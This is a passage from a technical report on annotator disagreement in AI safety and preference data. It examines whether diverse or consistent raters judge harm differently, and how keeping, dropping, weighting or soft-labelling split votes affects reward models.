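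They also simulated panels of five to see which images one group would probably flag and everyone else would probably pass. For South Asian, Latinx and Black annotators, there were 24 to 28 such images among the 450 chosen for possible bias, or about 6%. A developer relying on the majority vote of a panel without members of those groups would never learn about these images.

In this study, expert annotators trained in safety policy missed many images showing bias that the more diverse group considered harmful. In DICES, by contrast, the experts flagged more than the crowd. The two studies suggest that each group misses some harms, so neither a majority of ordinary annotators nor an expert's label should automatically settle a disagreement.

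Recruiting by background won't capture most disagreement either. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 Americans to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%.

Individuals nevertheless seem to have fairly stable standards. When Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted their ratings of the other 50 with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Some of the improvement may just come from learning how high a person tends to rate everything, which wouldn't cause disagreement in a direct comparison.

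### Do extreme harms bring agreement?

If people agree about extreme harms, the majority label will usually be correct in those cases, and split votes will mostly concern less serious ones. This would considerably weaken the argument for treating low-consensus comparisons as the most important for safety.

The PluriHarms data fit that pattern. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each of thousands of prompts, from benign (0) to unambiguously harmful (1), and selected 150 of them. Annotators' ratings varied most for prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One divisive prompt was a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm, which could come from a nurse or from someone in danger.

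There is little evidence about the extremes because the researchers deliberately concentrated on the middle levels. They aimed to take only 3% of the prompts, or four or five, from the two most harmful levels. The intended levels also matched people's average ratings only roughly, with a correlation of 0.59.

The scale's upper limit of 100 probably also contributed to agreement about the worst prompts. This matters less here than for whether people's opinions about them really vary less. If everyone rates a request between 95 and 100, they agree that it is harmful, even if a longer scale would have shown differences in how appalled they were.

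Other studies suggest that raters don't always agree on serious subjects. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes, but single-rater intraclass correlations were still only 0.09 to 0.30 across eight aspects of the responses.

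Raters disagreed most when the user's condition was severe. On a five-point scale, their ratings deviated from the average by 0.55 points for severe cases, 0.50 for moderate cases and 0.51 for mild ones. The deviation was 0.60 for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for responses that might punish behaviour related to ADHD. According to the paper's abstract, suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but in the detailed results the deviation was very slightly higher for responses that might reinforce hallucinations.

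These differences are small, and severity here describes the user's situation rather than the quality of the response. The psychiatrists' average ratings were between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5, so most of the responses they disagreed about weren't terrible. They disagreed about how a chatbot should handle a dangerous situation. One cared most about avoiding direct harm, another about whether the user would seek help, and the third about whether the response suited the user's culture and circumstances.

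Homan and colleagues also found that extreme cases can divide people. Using experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was, they estimated that Indigenous annotators would call a benign conversation unsafe 20% of the time and an extreme one 53% of the time. The increase for White annotators was only 11 percentage points. At 53%, the Indigenous annotators were almost evenly split, so they disagreed with each other more as the conversations got worse.

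But there were only ten Indigenous annotators. The experts' rating also reflected how hard the user was trying to provoke the chatbot, while the annotators judged only the chatbot's last reply. If someone sends a vile message and the chatbot politely changes the subject, an expert could call the conversation extreme while an annotator reasonably calls the reply safe.

People probably agree that the most blatantly dangerous requests are harmful, but they may still disagree about how best to respond to a dangerous situation. A developer who looks only at split votes would find many of these difficult responses but would miss errors that few annotators recognise. For example, if only one annotator in ten would recognise a wrong drug dose, there is a 59% chance that none of five annotators will flag it, and the potentially fatal answer will then enter the training data as unanimously safe.

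### Are stricter annotators more reliable?

Ghafouri and colleagues offer another reason to doubt majority verdicts about harm. They reanalysed the PluriHarms ratings and found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. If consistent people are better judges, an ordinary majority vote will underestimate harm.

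To measure consistency, they grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings picked at random. A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly. Annotators with higher average harm ratings tended to have lower ratios (correlation −0.65).

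The paper also reports that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but this figure seems too high. According to the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. Adding the two counts gives 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure probably includes both.

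One objection is that people who rate everything near the top of the scale have less room to be inconsistent. Ratings near the bottom show how this can happen. Two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6 out of 100, and 89% of annotators gave the two questions ratings within 15 points of each other. Only 63% did so for two equivalent questions about finding security flaws in software, which averaged 48 and 49.

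Dividing by each annotator's own variance deals with part of this problem. An annotator who rates everything between 80 and 100 varies less both within each theme and overall, so the ratio needn't change.

It doesn't help as much if the ceiling affects some themes more than others. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five mild prompts 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and five serious ones 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A strict annotator would rate everything 30 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so the serious prompts get 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. For the serious theme, the ratio is 0.17 for the strict annotator and 0.38 for the lenient one. For the mild theme, it is 0.53 for the strict annotator and 0.38 for the lenient one. Averaged over both themes, the two annotators' ratios are nearly equal. The ceiling could therefore explain the finding only if strict annotators rated most of the themes near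 the top.

A bigger concern is that the ratio can penalise good judgment. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts with different levels of harm, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary within a theme. For example, two questions about pupils' school records had average ratings of 28 and 51, presumably because one asked about a wider range of personal details. An annotator who rates those questions differently will look less consistent than one who gives 90 to anything involving children's data.

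Some annotators were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems differed only in wording, but 24% of annotators gave them scores more than 30 points apart. One annotator scored them 100 and 0.

A fairer test would show annotators the same prompts twice, use the repeats to judge their consistency, and then compare how harmful consistent and inconsistent annotators consider a separate set of prompts. The 13-point difference is a good reason to check who is voting, but it doesn't show that the stricter annotators are right. The paper leaves open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

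### Two unsafe answers or two refusals

Some comparisons are hard to interpret even when every annotator is careful, because annotators disagree about what "better" means. Suppose a user asks how to make a weapon and both outputs give instructions, one accurate and the other too muddled to work. Annotators who take "better" to mean more helpful will choose the accurate instructions, while those who take it to mean less harmful will choose the muddled ones. Adding more annotators won't resolve that disagreement.

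A unanimous vote could be just as misleading. If all five annotators choose the muddled instructions, the reward model learns to score them above the accurate ones, but the comparison doesn't record that both are unacceptable. If they all choose the accurate ones, the model learns to reward competent help with making weapons. An option to reject both outputs is therefore especially valuable here.

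Annotators also often disagree when both responses are refusals. Zhang and colleagues connect this disagreement with research on "soft" and "hard" refusals and on rules for when each is appropriate. A soft refusal might explain the problem and offer some other help, while a hard one simply declines. If the user wanted help with a forged document, the choice between them is mostly a matter of tone, so a split vote has little to do with safety.

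Jafari and colleagues point out that an outright refusal can feel dismissive to someone in crisis and leave them without information about where to get help. When a user is thinking about suicide, an annotator's choice between a curt refusal and one that gives a crisis line's number is a safety judgment that matters a great deal, even though a dataset might label both outputs as refusals.

### Keep the dissent or write a rule?

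Developers could keep dissent as a warning. They could record every flag and send disputed outputs to someone with relevant knowledge, or make the policy more cautious about similar requests. Zhang and colleagues note that some developers may want a model to refuse if any user thinks it should.

Taken literally, that standard is far too strict. At least 5% of the PluriHarms annotators gave one of the Goldman Sachs questions a harm score above 30, since their two scores were more than 30 points apart. If 5% of people would object to a harmless question, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five annotators will, and a 99% chance that at least one of 100 will. Collecting more opinions would make the model refuse more, even if nobody's opinion changed. A better standard would be the share of annotators who object, with a threshold that depends on how bad the harm would be and how often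 annotators raise false alarms.

Alternatively, these cases can be settled with written rules, which work well when people agree on the facts but apply different standards. Jafari and colleagues asked the psychiatrists to rate how clearly each response stated the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 163 of the 170 cases where the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2. An average of 3 represents neither view. If a written rule either required an explicit reminder or accepted a referral as enough, annotators would know what to check.

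Rules also suit comparisons in which both outputs are unsafe. The developer can decide in advance that if both outputs give weapon instructions, neither may be preferred, and that a response to a suicidal user must include a way to get help. Annotators then only have to check whether each output meets those conditions, which is easier than deciding which of two violations is better.

However, a rule can make annotators agree without making them right. Telling annotators that a referral is enough won't show whether users understand they are talking to a machine. The people who write the rules can also overlook harms, as the trained annotators in Rastogi and colleagues' study did with biased images.

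The two approaches therefore work best for different kinds of disagreement. If annotators understand an output the same way but disagree about what is allowed, the developer should choose a rule and explain the choice. If one annotator sees a slur, a wrong dose or a threat that the others missed, the developer should investigate before discarding that vote. Asking for a short reason with each flag would often distinguish these cases. Objections that no existing rule covers would also show the developer where a new one is needed.

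## What happens when low-consensus comparisons are kept, dropped or given less weight?

Keeping low-consensus comparisons usually lowers a reward model's accuracy only slightly, and training on a mixture of high- and low-consensus comparisons can work better than training on high-consensus ones alone. Dropping low-consensus comparisons tends to look best when the test set also leaves them out. Several recent methods improve results by removing suspected errors or giving them less weight, but their experiments mostly don't show what happens to comparisons that careful people disagree about.

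### How a three-to-two vote changes the scores

Suppose three of five annotators prefer output A to output B, and let d be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. If the dataset records only the majority label, the Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the predicted probability that A is preferred. This loss always falls as d grows, so training keeps pushing d up, just as it would after a unanimous vote.

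With a soft label of 0.6, the penalty is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d). It is lowest when the predicted chance is also 60%, at a score difference of log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. A label of 0.75 gives a difference of 1.10, and a label of 0.95 gives 2.94. Beyond the best value, the penalty rises again:

| Score difference | Penalty with a majority label | Penalty with a soft label of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
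| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

In practice, the score gaps learned from majority labels stay limited because one network has to fit all the pairs and developers stop training early. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of models, says its reward models were trained for only one pass through the data because longer training could lead to overfitting. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, saw the same problem on MultiPref, where accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 74.2% after two passes to 70.9% after three.

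Developers can get much of the effect of soft labels without using them. Entering the five votes as five separate comparisons gives the same average penalty. Picking one vote at random from each pair also gives the same penalty when averaged over many pairs, though each label is noisier. A reward model trained on single votes can therefore learn that certain kinds of outputs are close in quality, provided it doesn't train long enough to memorise individual votes.

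Soft labels are also imprecise when they come from only a few votes. If 60% of all annotators would prefer A, the share in a panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. A unanimous panel produces a label of 1, which again favours an unlimited reward gap, even though five people will often agree by chance when the real share is 88%.

### The standard alternatives

The table shows the penalty that each treatment gives a pair whose recorded winner leads by d:

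| Treatment | Penalty | Score difference with the lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | −log σ(d) | No limit |
| Soft label of 0.6 | −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d) | 0.41 |
| Drop the pair | 0 | Any |
| Weight w | −w log σ(d) | No limit |
| Label smoothing of 10% | −0.9 log σ(d) − 0.1 log σ(−d) | 2.20 |
| Margin m | −log σ(d − m) | No limit |
| Tie, as a label of 0.5 | −0.5 log σ(d) − 0.5 log σ(−d) | 0 |

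If a developer drops a pair, the scores of its two outputs depend entirely on what the model learns from other pairs.

Giving a split pair less weight slows learning from it but doesn't limit how large the gap between the two scores can become. When the scores are equal, a majority label with a weight of 0.2 widens the gap at the same rate as a soft label of 0.6. The soft label stops widening the gap at 0.41, while the weighted majority label keeps widening it indefinitely.

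Label smoothing treats every recorded winner as if it had won, say, 90% of the votes. This limits overconfidence but treats unanimous and divided pairs identically. A related correction assumes that a known share of labels is wrong. If that share is 10%, the predicted chance that the dataset records A as the winner becomes 0.9σ(d) + 0.1σ(−d), where d is A's score minus B's. The score difference can then grow freely, but the loss on a single label can't exceed 2.30, so a few wrong labels can't dominate training.

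Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model one source of such errors by assuming that annotators either judge a pair carefully or choose at random. Someone who chooses at random on 20% of comparisons will pick the wrong output 10% of the time, even if every careful reader prefers the other one. With five such annotators, about 8% of these clear-cut pairs would still get a three-to-two vote. But carelessness would have to be extreme to produce the same split among a large number of annotators, because 80% of the votes would have to be random for the preferred output's share to fall from 100% to 60%.

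Margins are based on how strongly each annotator prefers an output, not on how much annotators agree. For Llama 2, annotators rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, and stronger preferences got a larger margin. Lambert gives the example of two outputs rated 5 and 2, with a margin of 3. If the reward model already scores the better output 3 points higher, the penalty is 0.69 with the margin and 0.05 without it, so training continues to separate their scores. Pairs with slight preferences stay in the data but have less effect on the scores.

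*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the margin because its benefit diminished as the dataset grew, but still filtered out pairs with similar responses. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that margins helped across the whole dataset. For pairs with strong preferences, margins alone made little difference, but margins combined with soft labels worked well.

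Developers can train on ties as soft labels of 0.5 or have the model predict ties explicitly. In the Rao-Kupper model, a standard extension of Bradley-Terry, A wins with probability σ(d − t) and B wins with probability σ(−d − t), where d is A's score minus B's and t is a threshold. The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With t = 0.5, two outputs with equal scores tie 24% of the time, and outputs 2 points apart tie 11% of the time. Many developers discard ties, which removes direct evidence that two outputs are about equally good or equally bad. Kaufmann and colleagues discarded the 26% of MultiPref's annotations that were ties.

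### An early test with summaries

Gooding and Mansoor tested the effect of annotator agreement by training the same 13-billion-parameter reward model on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. They drew the comparisons from the OpenAI summarisation data, using only pairs with more than one annotator. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a balanced mix of agreement levels, and one was random.

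The model trained on low-agreement pairs learned slowest and was clearly the least accurate. The model trained on the balanced mix was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained on high-agreement pairs. The 1,267 test comparisons were a random sample, so they didn't favour models trained on clear pairs. Gooding and Mansoor argue that models may learn only superficial differences from pairs with an obvious winner, while they learn finer ones from harder pairs.

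The low-agreement set is an extreme case. When a vote splits 11 to 11, the recorded winner is arbitrary, so a model can learn little from a dataset full of such pairs. The set's poor result doesn't mean that adding some divided pairs to a normal dataset is harmful. All four sets were also the same size, whereas filtering an existing dataset usually shrinks it.

The choice of pairs also affected which qualities the reward model valued. Gooding and Mansoor compared its scores with expert ratings of news summaries. These are the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model:

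| Quality of the summary | Low agreement | High agreement | Balanced mix | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.13 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Factual consistency with the source | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Relevance | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The balanced mix did best on coherence and relevance, but the high-agreement set did far better on factual consistency. If the worst summaries are those that misstate the source, the most accurate reward model overall was not the best at identifying them. The random set came close to the top on everything. This is odd if agreement levels explain the differences, because the random set should have contained a range of levels, like the balanced mix. Each set had only 2,000 comparisons, so some of these gaps may be due to which pairs it happened to contain.

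### Dropping split votes from a chatbot's data

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) repeated this kind of test with data from a commercial social chatbot. Three annotators judged which of two responses was more engaging. The researchers trained reward models on unanimous pairs only, on all the votes, or on one random vote from each pair. They evaluated each model on two test sets, one with a random vote for every pair and one with only unanimous pairs.

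| Training data | Model type | Accuracy on random votes | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these data | Single-output | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs | Single-output | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All votes | Single-output | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random vote | Single-output | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| No training on these data | Paired | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs | Paired | 60.6% | 72.9% |
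| All votes | Paired | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random vote | Paired | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Single-output models score each response separately, as most reward models do, while paired models take both responses as input together. For single-output models, training on one random vote per pair gave the best result on both test sets. For paired models, training on unanimous pairs worked best when the test pairs were also unanimous, and training on all votes worked best when the test used random votes. The largest gap between the three kinds of training data was only slightly more than one percentage point, so dropping split votes probably made hardly any difference.

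Disagreement between annotators limits how accurately any model can predict a randomly chosen vote. If a pair splits two to one, even a model that always predicts the majority will be right only two thirds of the time. The paper reasonably concludes that unanimous pairs are better for detecting whether training has improved a model. But a developer who tests only on unanimous pairs can't tell whether filtering has made the model worse on pairs where annotators disagree.

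Training on one random vote per pair worked about as well as training only on the unanimous pairs, which took three votes per pair to identify. For the same money, a developer could collect single votes on three times as many pairs, which would probably help more than filtering.

This may not apply to every task. Engagement is a matter of taste, and according to the paper, factual work may need stricter agreement. The same project kept only high-consensus data for deciding when the chatbot should generate an image.

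### Using agreement to measure strength

Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement to decide how far apart two outputs' scores should be. They trained on one random vote per pair from MultiPref. To measure agreement, they counted a clear preference for the recorded winner as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracted preferences for the loser in the same way, and divided by the number of votes.

The method divides comparisons into small groups, usually of four or five, and ranks those in each group by annotator agreement. It trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking, with the largest score differences for the comparisons annotators agreed on most. It also places an imaginary comparison with a score difference of zero at the bottom of each ranking, which trains the model to score the recorded winners above the losers. With only one comparison per group, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry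 training.

The method raised the average score on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, from 52.6% to 55.6% over 30 runs. The gains were mainly in safety, mathematics, and a category that tests how models handle ties. The method also matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.

Using the same agreement figures as soft labels had a much smaller effect. The benchmark score rose by 0.5 percentage points with one version and fell by 0.4 with another, and neither change was statistically significant. One explanation is that single votes already carry similar information on average. Another is how the first version converted agreement into labels. If all four annotators slightly prefer A, their agreement is 0.5 and the label becomes 0.75, which limits the score difference to 1.10 even though nobody preferred B.

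The ranking method needs fairly accurate agreement data. When the researchers shuffled half of the agreement values, the method did worse than ordinary training. Completely random rankings lowered the benchmark score to 47.7%, but they still raised accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs from 70.9% to 72.2%, probably because they reduced overfitting.

Neither test was limited to high-agreement pairs. However, the MultiPref test used majority labels and left out ties, so a model got no credit for predicting that two outputs were close. The method also needs several votes per pair, which few datasets have. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found four suitable public datasets, with about 8,000 to 40,000 pairs each.

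### Trusting some annotators more than others

A three-to-two vote is weaker evidence for the majority's answer if the two dissenters are usually right. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate how reliable each annotator is and use this to settle split votes. They first guess whether the true result of each comparison is A, B or a tie. They then calculate how often each annotator gives each answer for each true result, use those rates to improve the guesses, and repeat until the estimates stabilize.

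The method drops comparisons that it infers to be ties and weights the rest by agreement. Where p is the share of reliability-weighted votes for one side, the agreement score is

s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With five equally reliable annotators, s is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.28 for four to one and 0.03 for three to two. The formula ½(tanh(s) + 1) converts these to weights of 0.88, 0.64 and 0.51, so a three-to-two vote gets 58% of the weight of a unanimous one.

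Huang and colleagues didn't train a reward model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs directly. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other, with a penalty of the same form as Bradley-Terry. These are the win rates for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on MultiPref:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
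|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Dropping pairs with the least confident votes | 36.08% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Inferred preferences only, dropping ties | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Both parts of the method | 38.30% | 46.6% |

Agreement weights had almost no effect on their own. Most of the improvement came from inferring the preferences and dropping the ties, which made up 29% of MultiPref pairs, up from 12% under ordinary averaging. Stronger weighting, with s itself as the weight, gave a length-adjusted win rate of 35.54%, compared with 37.48% without weights. But this also reduced the total effect of the training data, as the paper notes, so the low weights on split votes may not have caused the lower win rate.

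Results for other models varied. With a Qwen model and ordinary DPO, the full method lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. Some of the biggest gains came where training without the method had made the model much worse. On HelpSteer2, training a Llama model with SimPO, a variant of DPO, cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With the method, the win rate after training was 25.6%, still below the original.

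The improvement on HelpSteer2 also can't come from knowing which annotators are reliable, because the dataset doesn't identify them. Huang and colleagues instead treated everyone who gave the first rating of a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The improvement more likely came from dropping inferred ties, since these made up 32% of the pairs.

Both benchmarks use a language model to judge a model's answers against those of an older GPT-4 model. They contain no held-out human votes, so filtering such votes for agreement isn't a problem here, but the benchmarks also can't measure how well the model reflects people in the minority.

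The main worry with this approach is how it treats annotators who often disagree with the others. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has one true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary and not an objectively correct answer. Under this assumption, such annotators will look unreliable, whether they are careless or the only ones who notice a certain kind of harm.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) filters users without checking whether they agree with one another. It shows them responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and assumes that attentive users will favour the stronger one more often, while careless users will choose at random. It keeps only the votes of users who appear attentive. This can preserve disagreements between attentive users, but a user who dislikes something the stronger model often does could look careless.

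### Removing suspected errors

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to find wrong labels without using multiple votes. Optimal transport matches two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here, the sets are the labelled outputs and the reward model's predictions. A pair's mismatch is small if the two texts are similar and the label is close to the prediction. The method matches only a fixed share of the data, so the examples with the largest mismatch stay unmatched and don't affect training. If about 20% of labels are wrong, matching about 80% of the data works best.

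To test this, the researchers deliberately flipped labels in three datasets. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It also beat fifteen other methods for noisy labels on this measure, some only narrowly.

The researchers tested on the original labels, without filtering them for agreement. But the flipped training labels were deliberate errors, so the experiment shows that the method can cope with artificial mistakes, but not whether it would also discard sincere minority judgments.

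The method could also discard warnings about rare faults. For example, a dataset might contain fifty good answers about a medicine and one almost identical answer that gives a fatal dose. Even if an annotator correctly labels that answer as bad, the method may leave the label out because it looks inconsistent with the labels on the similar answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on correct labels being more consistent across similar texts than wrong ones.

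Their paper also estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, are noisy. This is the share that an automatic tool called Cleanlab flagged as potentially wrong, and nobody checked those labels by hand. The figure for SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes, is 48%. If 48% of SHP's labels really were wrong, they would be barely more accurate than random guesses.

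Many of the flagged labels may be correct votes that make sense only as comparisons. *Llama 2* lists about 166,000 comparisons in Anthropic's data, but Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, probably because they split each pair in two and labelled the winner good and the loser bad. The better of two terrible outputs would then be labelled good, and the worse of two excellent ones bad. A tool that looks for inconsistent labels would flag both labels, even if the annotator chose correctly. This would also explain why the tool flagged only 1% to 6% of labels in the three datasets where outputs have their own ratings.

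### Selecting easy or difficult pairs

Some researchers select pairs by difficulty, with or without information about agreement. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a simulation that appears to support keeping only the easy pairs. Between 10% and 80% of the training comparisons were ambiguous, meaning each output had a 40% to 60% chance of winning. The reward model's choices got worse as the share of ambiguous pairs rose. The paper concludes that developers may need to filter out such pairs.

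That conclusion doesn't follow from the design. The ambiguous pairs replaced clear ones, so the model lost useful data as the noise increased. To find out whether filtering helps, the researchers would have needed to compare a model trained on all the data with one trained on only the remaining clear pairs. They also tested every model on data without the added ambiguity, so handling close comparisons well would have done little to raise a model's score.

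*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* evaluated its model only on pairs where someone had called one answer much better, because people often changed their minds about slight preferences. This left 291 of 821 judgments. The restriction is understandable, but the reported accuracy of 72.8% applies only to the clearest 35% of cases.

Another approach is to use a model's confidence to identify clear pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a small language model to label pairs for a larger one, and relies more on the labels in which the small model has high confidence. This confidence can differ from human agreement. The small model may give a wrong label with high confidence when a subtle error divided the annotators, or have low confidence on a specialised question that they found easy.

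*DharmaOCR* (2026) is more directly relevant to bad outputs. The researchers were training models to read text from images and started with 237,260 pairs of transcriptions. They removed pairs in which both transcriptions were poor, reasoning that neither was a reliable example to learn from. They acknowledge that a pair with a wide gap in quality can still teach a model what to avoid, even when the better transcription is imperfect.

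This reasoning makes more sense for DPO than for a reward model. DPO makes the policy more likely to produce the preferred output relative to the other, so a preferred output that is still bad can be a bad example. A reward model only assigns scores, and it may later have to score many outputs that are just as bad.

### What filtering removes

If votes do split more often on pairs of bad outputs, an agreement filter will remove those pairs disproportionately. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs contain two bad outputs. For these pairs, each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the better output, and for the other pairs the chance is 88%. With five annotators per pair, different filters would leave the following:

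| Pairs kept | Pairs of bad outputs | Other pairs | Share with two bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| At least four votes for one side | 424 | about 8,000 | 5% |
| Unanimous votes | 88 | about 4,750 | 1.8% |

The strictest filter removes more than nine tenths of the bad pairs. In about 10 of the 88 that remain, all five annotators will have chosen the worse output.

A reward model trained without low-consensus comparisons can still learn that bad outputs are bad, because pairs of one good and one bad output usually have a clear winner, so most of them are kept. But it loses evidence about which of two bad outputs is worse, such as a needless refusal or a confident answer with a dangerous mistake. It then has to score them using what it learned from other data, and might score the dangerous answer higher because it is longer and sounds more helpful.

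Keeping these pairs with majority labels isn't ideal either. In this example, the majority would choose the worse output in about 32% of the bad pairs, and the reward model would be trained on each of those labels as if it were certain. Soft labels would average 0.6 in favour of the better output, which is the correct strength of preference, but they still wouldn't record that both outputs are unacceptable.

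Such pairs can make up a large part of safety data. In Llama 2's safety comparisons, both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Applying the *DharmaOCR* rule would remove about a third of this dataset. Meta kept the pairs with two unsafe responses. It filtered by safety rather than by annotator agreement, leaving out any comparison where the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also find the safer response better.

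If people agree most about bad outputs, as Son and colleagues found for Korean answers, dropping low-consensus comparisons would instead remove mainly pairs of good outputs. The reward model would then be worse at telling a good answer from an excellent one. Whichever outputs people disagree about most, a developer could reduce the damage by filtering separately at each quality level, for example by dropping the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement among bad outputs and the same share among good ones.

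## Can a reward model learn how much people disagree?

A reward model can learn to recognise some of the outputs people disagree about, but only moderately well so far. Ordinary reward models can't, even when trained on every annotator's vote. Distributional reward models, which predict a spread of judgments for each output as well as an average, do somewhat better. However, votes alone aren't enough to determine how large that spread is or whether a disagreement is lasting or just noise.

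### A spread for each output

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of comparisons in which people's opinions of an item vary around an average. Applied to reward models, it gives each output an average score r and a dispersion s, the standard deviation of people's opinions of it. If those opinions follow bell curves, and a person's opinion of A is unrelated to their opinion of B, then

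P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose A is better than B by 1 on average. How many people prefer A depends on the dispersion. The last column shows the score difference that a Bradley-Terry model would infer from the same votes:

| Dispersion of each output | People who prefer A | Bradley-Terry score difference |
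|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 68% | 0.8 |

The real difference is 1 in every row, but the Bradley-Terry model estimates a smaller one when people judge the outputs inconsistently. If bad outputs had a dispersion of 1.5 and good ones 0.5, the model would put two good outputs about three times as far apart as two bad ones with the same real difference. It would therefore understate how much worse a dangerous answer is than a useless one.

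Unequal dispersions also make the Bradley-Terry scores inconsistent. For example, a disputed output might have an average of 2 and a dispersion of 1.5, while two clearer ones have averages of 3 and 4 and dispersions of 0.5. Votes between outputs with adjacent averages imply score differences of 1.0 and 2.5, which add up to 3.5, but direct votes between the disputed output and the best one imply a difference of only 2.2. In principle, a model can use such mismatches to work out which outputs people dispute. But most preference datasets have only one or two pairs per prompt, so a reward model has to infer dispersion from similar texts elsewhere in the data.

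The assumption that a person's opinions of two outputs are unrelated can be badly wrong. The five annotators in the first table of this report differed only in severity, and all five preferred output X to output W. Under this assumption, Thurstone's formula would predict that 67% of them did.

### What ordinary reward models do with split votes

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. They wanted to know how strongly a model favours one output when people disagree. One HelpSteer2 model, trained to predict the combined helpfulness rating, put the two outputs this far apart on average:

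| Annotators' preferences | Gap between predicted ratings |
|---|---|
| They agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| They had strong preferences in opposite directions | 1.34 |
| All diverging preferences | 1.22 |
| Most of them called it a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models favour one output about as decisively when annotators diverge as when they agree. This fairly describes the strongest disagreements in this table, but the gap for all diverging pairs is halfway between the gaps for agreed winners and ties.

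Training the same model on every individual rating cut the gap to 0.68 for pairs with an agreed winner and 0.34 for ties. Because the gap shrank for both, this training doesn't help to pick out the disputed pairs.

To measure detection directly, the researchers used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair above a randomly chosen pair without strong disagreement. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between a pair's two scores as the sign of disagreement, and the resulting AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.49. Two much larger public models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

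### Soft labels help in some places and hurt in others

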